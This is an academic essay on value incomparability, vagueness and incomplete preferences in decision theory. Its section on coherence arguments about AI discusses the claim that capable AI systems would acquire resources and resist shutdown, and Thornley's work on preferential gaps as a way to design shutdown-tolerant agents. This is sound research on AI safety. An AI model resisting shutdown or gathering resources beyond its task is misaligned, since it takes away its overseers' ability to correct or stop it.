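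Chang's argument from perplexity uses a sorting game. Jack has to put Herbert in either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. He knows everything about Herbert's hair and sees that Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can pick a pile arbitrarily, and nothing is left to puzzle him. But if someone arbitrarily declares that banking is a better career than interior design, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. She now calls this "resolutional remainder" and stresses that it is not a feeling, since the question remains open even if the person who made the declaration has no doubts.

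Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016), replies that Jack's decision seems easy only because nothing important depends on it. He describes a machine that will scramble a woman called Alpha so badly that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. Before going in, Alpha receives some luxuries, in return for which someone will have to do forced labour. She must choose whether that will be Omega or a third person, Beta, and Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she ought to choose Omega, because the luxuries were her own. If she is not, she ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less. It is therefore indeterminate what she ought to do. Yet it would seem callous to flip a coin, and she could reasonably go on wondering whether she had done the right thing.

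Chang has her own low-stakes example. A primary school teacher who arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful has not settled which of them is, although hardly anything depends on it. This is a good answer if only the size of the stakes matters. But Williams also says that the vague word in his cases is morally significant, which suggests a better explanation. Jack's choice of a pile does not show that Herbert was bald all along, but we have lost interest in whether he was. We still care which painting is more beautiful, because the answer bears on which one to admire.

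Chang anticipates this kind of reply. She objects that if making "better" more precise never settles a hard case, vagueness does not help explain why the case is hard. Alpha's predicament is a counterexample. Her choice is hard because it is indeterminate whether she is Omega, and stipulating that the name "Alpha" applies to Omega would not help her. A question can therefore remain open after a stipulation even when the difficulty comes from indeterminacy, so Chang's argument from perplexity does not rule out indeterminacy.

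Chang also points out that an adjective can be vague when its comparative is not. "Long" is vague, but "longer than" need not be. This is true of length, but Silk, in *Comparative Vagueness*, gives examples of comparatives that are vague because it is fuzzy how much of a property makes a difference. "Better career" is plausibly vague in this way.

### If borderline claims have hidden truth values

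Broome treats a borderline claim as neither true nor false. Epistemicists hold that every borderline claim is either true or false, but that we cannot know which. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) apply this theory to the small-improvement argument and conclude that the options in its hard cases are comparable if those cases are borderline and epistemicism is true. They do not defend either condition.

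Epistemicism alone does not guarantee comparability. An epistemicist could say that law and philosophy are incomparable over a range of salaries, and that the range has sharp edges that nobody can locate. Flanigan and Halstead reply that exact equality at any salary would rule out such a range. If law is exactly as good as philosophy at one salary, then by mixed transitivity it is better at every higher salary and worse at every lower one. So an epistemicist who believes in the range has to deny that the careers are equally good at any salary. Flanigan and Halstead find this implausible, because even someone who knew all the facts about two such options could not be certain that they were not equal.

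The step from equality to comparability is sound. The rest of the argument is less persuasive, because an incomparabilist never believed that the options were exactly tied, and the small-improvement argument is her reason for rejecting a tie. Being unable to rule out a tie with certainty is also a poor reason to believe in one.

Flanigan and Halstead also argue from the epistemicist view that every vague adjective has a sharp boundary. Suppose Elton is just creative enough to count as creative, and Freddie falls just short. If a creative person is always more creative than someone who is not creative, Elton is more creative than Freddie, even though their talents are too different for anyone to tell. So at least some pairs that look incomparable are comparable. A slight improvement would presumably also make Freddie exactly as creative as Elton, and an exact tie rules out incomparability.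 The same reasoning would count against parity. Flanigan and Halstead accept that the assumption about creative people may not apply to everything we call good. Gustafsson, for instance, has defended a theory on which some lives are neither good, bad nor neutral, and a good life need not be better than one of these.

On Broome's theory of vagueness, whether the small-improvement argument is sound depends on how we word its premises. In a borderline case, "law is not better than philosophy" is neither true nor false, so an argument with this premise is unsound. "It is not true that law is better than philosophy" is true, and Flanigan and Halstead accept that an argument with premises of this form is sound on his theory. But that argument shows only that none of the three relations truly holds. For an epistemicist, the two wordings are equivalent, and if the careers are comparable, at least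 one premise is false under either wording.

Epistemicism implies that, at some salary, one more dollar makes law the better career. Chang doubts that there is always such a precise truth that "we are too stupid to discover". Flanigan and Halstead answer that her view and Broome's have sharp boundaries too. In the simple version of Broome's theory, there is an exact salary at which law goes from borderline better to definitely better. On Chang's view, there is an exact salary at which law stops being on a par with philosophy and becomes better. Neither salary seems any easier to find than the epistemicist's. Broome has since acknowledged that there are borderline cases of borderline cases, but he leaves them out of his theory for simplicity. Other philosophers have developed versions of his approach to vagueness that allow for them, although Flanigan and Halstead note that nobody had yet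 applied these to comparability.

### The logic of "as good as"

Dorr and colleagues argue for comparability without choosing between these theories of vagueness. They assume only that every claim of the form "*P* or not *P*" holds, which Broome and the epistemicists both accept. Their evidence is that people infer without hesitation that Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's from the premise that Taylor's isn't as good, and that Kyle's is at least as good from the premise that Taylor's is no better. If the two papers could be incomparable, both inferences could lead from a truth to a falsehood.

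The inferences seem just as valid with "beautiful" and other words that combine several dimensions, where we would expect comparability to fail most often. They even seem valid with made-up adjectives. Dorr and colleagues think that the best explanation is a general rule about comparatives: if two things can be assessed for F at all, then one of them is at least as F as the other. (The condition is there because the square root of two, for example, has no height to compare with the Eiffel Tower's.)

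This is good evidence. If law and philosophy were strictly incomparable, it would be true that law isn't as good a career as philosophy and that philosophy isn't as good a career as law. Hardly anyone would say both. An incomparabilist can suggest that "not as good as" usually conveys "worse than", but she then has to explain why it does so even for the kinds of things she thinks are often incomparable.

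Dorr and colleagues also argue from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, on which anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Flanigan and Halstead made the same assumption about creativity. The principle is a problem for incomparability in exactly the cases that the small-improvement argument uses. If law and philosophy are incomparable, then either both are good careers or neither is, since otherwise the good one would be better. The same is true of philosophy and the better-paid legal career. So the legal career is good with the raise if and only if it is good without it, however we draw the line between good careers and the rest.

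Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. Strong Monotonicity is open to challenge. Both sides can agree that if law is a good career and philosophy is at least as good as law, then philosophy is a good career too. It follows that if law is good and philosophy is not, philosophy is not at least as good as law. But this shows that law is better only if we assume that the two careers are comparable.

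## Incomplete preferences and the case for expected-utility maximization

The preference version of the small-improvement argument threatens the standard theory of rational choice under risk, according to which rational agents maximize expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Thornley sets them out roughly as follows in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

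- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

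The theorem requires completeness because utilities are numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is greater. An agent who prefers neither law nor philosophy would have to give them the same utility. A small raise would then make law's utility higher, so the agent would have to prefer law with the raise to philosophy. An agent with hard-case preferences doesn't prefer it, so no utility function can represent those preferences.

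Thornley argues that an agent's preferences may be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. An arbitrary choice may reflect a preferential gap rather than indifference, and a small improvement to one option would reveal the gap. For example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

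In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson explains why the test matters. Relabelling all of an agent's indifference as preferential gaps, with nothing else changed, would make the agent no easier to exploit, and completeness would have no practical content. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least one slight worsening of one of the options, and compares this requirement with Raz's test for incomparable values. Similarly, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a utility function can represent even incomplete preferences over a finite set of states if those preferences never show the small-improvement pattern.

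### Several utility functions at once

Robert Aumann's 1962 theory kept a single utility function, which gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. But X can also have the higher expected utility when the agent doesn't prefer it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to recover all of the agent's preferences from a set of utility functions. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's on every function in the set.

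Aumann's example, which Gustafsson retells, compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. The agent prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but there need not be an exact probability at which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent's preferences are represented by two utility functions. Both assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. The agent then has a preferential gap whenever the probability of coffee is between 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering that probability from 0.50 to 0.49 improves the lottery on both functions, but not enough to make the agent prefer it to the cocoa.

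In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau studies agents whose probabilities and utilities can both be imprecise. Removing completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a convex set of expected utilities, one that includes every mixture of its members. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) extends the method to quantum settings.

Incomplete preferences can cause a problem even in a single choice. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this principle, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences.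 The first assigns 10 to law, 0 to philosophy and 4 to journalism, and the second assigns 0 to law, 10 to philosophy and 4 to journalism. A coin toss between law and philosophy has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to journalism, but it prefers neither law nor philosophy to journalism. These preferences are odd, though an agent unsure how to weigh salary against interest might defend the toss as a way of hedging.

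### A series of trades

An agent without a utility function can still make reasonable choices. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat the small-improvement argument as one of three arguments of the same type and derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are a problem only if the underlying relation is complete. When choosing between *a+*, *a* and *b*, an agent with a preferential gap between *b* and the other two can rule out *a*, because it prefers *a+*, and choose either *a+* or *b*, because it prefers no other option to either. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between *b* and both *a* and *a+*, as in Raleigh's reversed argument, and its indifference would not be transitive.

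Incomplete preferences cause more trouble in a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent holds *a+*, the legal career with the raise. It can swap *a+* for *b*, the philosophical career, and then swap *b* for *a*, the legal career without the raise. It prefers neither option in either swap, so it may accept both swaps. It then ends up with *a* when it could have kept *a+*, even if it knew from the start which swaps it would be offered. Thornley and Gustafsson both credit this money pump to Chang's 1997 work.

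The agent's preferences permit each swap but require neither. Gustafsson calls such a money pump "non-forcing" and traces the distinction to his 2010 paper with Espinoza. A non-forcing pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at *b*, and the exploiter will then have swapped one career for another and gained nothing. The pump could still show that something is wrong with the agent's preferences, if no rational agent could end up at *a* through such swaps.

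Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up *a+* for *b*, it would refuse *a*. Following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, it would have done this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if it excluded Y, as worse than X, when the agent preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down X.

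Gustafsson considers a similar rule and rejects it. Once the agent has swapped *a+* for *b*, *a+* is no longer available, and treating it as relevant looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. On his principle of decision-tree separability, only the options still available should affect which choice is rational. Taking *a* at the second step is then not irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson infers that a rational agent would avoid this swap as a precaution, since it could lead to something worse than *a+* and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to *a+*.

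This precaution stops the original money pump but exposes the agent to another. The agent starts with the legal career at full pay and is still unable to rank law against philosophy after pay cuts of up to $2,000.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law with $1,000 less | Second offer |
| Second | Law with $2,000 less | Third offer |
| Third | Philosophy at full pay | Fourth offer |
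| Fourth | Philosophy with $1,000 less | Law at full pay |

The agent reasons backwards. It could accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks a worse-paid career in philosophy with no prospect of anything it prefers to philosophy at full pay. It would therefore accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer it would effectively be choosing between philosophy and law with $2,000 less, and it could choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks law with $2,000 less. As a precaution, the agent accepts law with $1,000 less, although it could have kept law at full pay by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing because the precaution requires the agent to accept the first offer.

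An agent that follows Thornley's rule can safely refuse all four offers. By the fourth, it has already turned down philosophy at full pay, so it will not take philosophy for less. Gustafsson recognizes that such a tie-breaking rule would block his argument if breaking it were irrational, so he needs separability. His charge of sunk-cost reasoning seems too strong, because people who commit that fallacy usually choose something they like less because of what they have already spent, whereas Thornley's rule applies only where the agent's preferences leave the choice open. But Gustafsson can still deny that rationality *requires* the rule. If it doesn't, an agent without the rule can make both swaps without being irrational at either step, and we still need to explain what went wrong.

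### Katie's holiday

The same sequence arises if hard cases are vague. In Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Katie is choosing between an expensive trip to Churchill in Canada, to see polar bears, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Neither seems better, and adding five Swedish kronor to the price of the Churchill trip does not make Florida better. Elson thinks that it is indeterminate which holiday is better for Katie, perhaps because her preferences are indeterminate, and that she may choose either. But if she may always choose either, she may swap Churchill for Florida and then swap Florida for the Churchill trip at the higher price.

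Elson's toy model scores each holiday by adding its adventure score to its price score times an exchange rate, which could be 0.5 or 0.6. Suppose that Churchill scores 11 for adventure and 0 for price, Florida scores 0 and 20, and the five kronor reduce Churchill's price score by 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, the totals are 11 for Churchill, 10.95 for the more expensive Churchill trip and 10 for Florida, so Katie's first swap is a mistake. At 0.6, Florida rises to 12 and the more expensive trip falls to 10.94, so the second swap is the mistake. If she chose either rate at the start and kept to it, she would never end up with the more expensive trip.

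Elson admits to lacking a convincing theory of such sequences. Chang, much like Thornley, restricts later choices in light of earlier ones, and Elson calls such a restriction ad hoc unless there is an argument for it. Vagueness may provide a reason for the restriction, since switching rates halfway through amounts to changing what "better" means. But nothing in the model requires Katie to keep the same rate. Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) develops a theory of single and sequential choices under indeterminacy, and Elson cites it as a view on which such choices must be truly random.

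### Coherence arguments about AI

These puzzles bear on a dispute about advanced AI systems. Some writers on AI risk argue that an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known version of this argument. Since capable AI systems would presumably avoid dominated strategies, these writers expect them to maximize expected utility. They often add that such systems would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

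Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness. Money-pump arguments could support the first step instead, but they rely on contestable assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

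Separability is less useful to defenders of the AI argument than to Gustafsson, because he is arguing about what rationality requires and they are predicting how advanced systems will behave. A system that follows the refusal rule avoids the money pump even if following the rule counts as honouring sunk costs. To predict that advanced systems will have complete preferences, defenders would have to explain why those systems would not adopt such a rule.

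Sami Petersen developed the reply formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, the agent may pick any plan that its preferences currently allow, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another currently allowed plan. Petersen proves that this protects the agent from both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards in the right way. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

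Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences are nevertheless unstable. John and David must share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of these, which is again the small-improvement pattern. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes allow the change he would otherwise veto. With the right probabilities, they would get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. The agreement gives the pair complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with this kind of incompleteness has an incentive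 to change itself in a similar way.

Their argument depends heavily on the veto rule. They acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the agreement. A pair that planned ahead while trading could accept anchovy as a step toward getting pepperoni, without any agreement. Petersen also rejects their conclusion that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

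One remaining worry is that an agent that avoids dominated plans might gradually come to behave as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls "trammelling". This matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that do not resist being shut down. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen either beforehand. For agents that meet options they had not foreseen, Petersen proves that they never complete all their preferences, however many choices they face. A reader's comment on Petersen's article objects that this merely moves all the trammelling to the first step. Once the agent has picked a plan, a complete ranking may indeed describe its behaviour equally well, but that ranking leaves out the other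 plans it was equally free to pick.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses the small-improvement test to argue that AI agents built as optimizers cannot recognize hard choices. If a system combines its objectives into a single score, it always ranks one option higher or ranks them equal. If it instead lists the options that it cannot improve in one respect without a loss in another, the list doesn't show whether two of them are equal, incomparable or ranked. Espinoza's objection would apply to the question of whether incommensurability is vagueness, which Wang leaves aside.

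### Gaps and unsettled preferences

Thornley, Petersen, and Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss Espinoza's objection, so its relevance to their debate is an inference. That relevance depends on whether the claim at issue is that some values are incomparable, that rationality permits incomplete preferences, or that a particular agent has incomplete preferences.

Espinoza's 2008 objection is about values and does not by itself affect the claim about rationality. But people often defend that claim by pointing to hard cases, and a similar objection applies to this defense. The person choosing a career may have complete but indeterminate preferences, so that she prefers law on some ways of making them precise and philosophy on others.

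The difference between indeterminate preferences and a real preferential gap matters for expected-utility theory. If an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms on every sharpening, the agent determinately maximizes expected utility, although it is indeterminate which utility function it uses. A hard case of this kind is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. An agent with a real preferential gap has no utility function. The same set of functions can describe either agent, as with the weights in the career model.

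Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. Suppose that an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but does not prefer X to Z. If its preferences have a gap between X and Z, making X slightly worse need not lead it to prefer Z, so an exploiter may be unable to complete the cycle. If its preferences are complete, then on every sharpening it either prefers Z to X or is indifferent between them. It therefore prefers Z to a slightly worse X on every sharpening, and the exploiter can complete the cycle as long as the agent still prefers the slightly worse X to Y.

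Whether the objection applies to a claim about a particular agent depends on how we know the agent's preferences. If a designer specifies that the agent has no preference unless all its utility functions agree, its preferences have gaps by construction. But if we only observe that the agent does not prefer law, with or without the raise, we do not know whether it has a gap or an unsettled preference.

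Espinoza has proposed a way to model incomplete preferences with probabilistic ones and to reveal them through behaviour. Suppose an agent picks law half of the time. Once the salary for law rises, an indifferent agent should pick it almost every time, while an agent with a gap in its preferences might pick it only slightly more often. These frequencies could therefore help to distinguish gaps from indifference. They would not distinguish gaps from indeterminacy, because an agent that settled on a new weight for salary at each choice could also pick law only slightly more often. In the career model, for example, the raise makes law better on only slightly more of the weights.

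Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest that incomparability could also be mistaken for irrationality. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, without giving people the option to call the answers incomparable. People forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and an AI system trained on their choices would treat this inconsistency as irrational. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that choice data can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, given an instrumental variable, a statistical tool for isolating one influence on choices. Their model, which they apply to the 2018 elections in Ohio, gives each option an upper and a lower utility. Such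 an interval could also represent a preference that is complete but indeterminate, so rejecting a single precise ranking would not by itself rule out indeterminacy.

Choices among three options could provide better evidence. In the earlier example with journalism, the agent prefers neither law nor philosophy to journalism. If it has preferential gaps and may take any option to which it prefers no other, it may choose journalism from all three. If its preferences are complete but indeterminate, journalism is never its favourite, because either law or philosophy scores at least 5 on any mixture of the two utility functions and journalism scores only 4. Regularly choosing journalism would therefore count against indeterminacy. But an agent with gaps might also avoid journalism, especially if it can toss a coin between law and philosophy, an option it prefers to journalism. Its choices would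 then match those of an agent with complete but indeterminate preferences.
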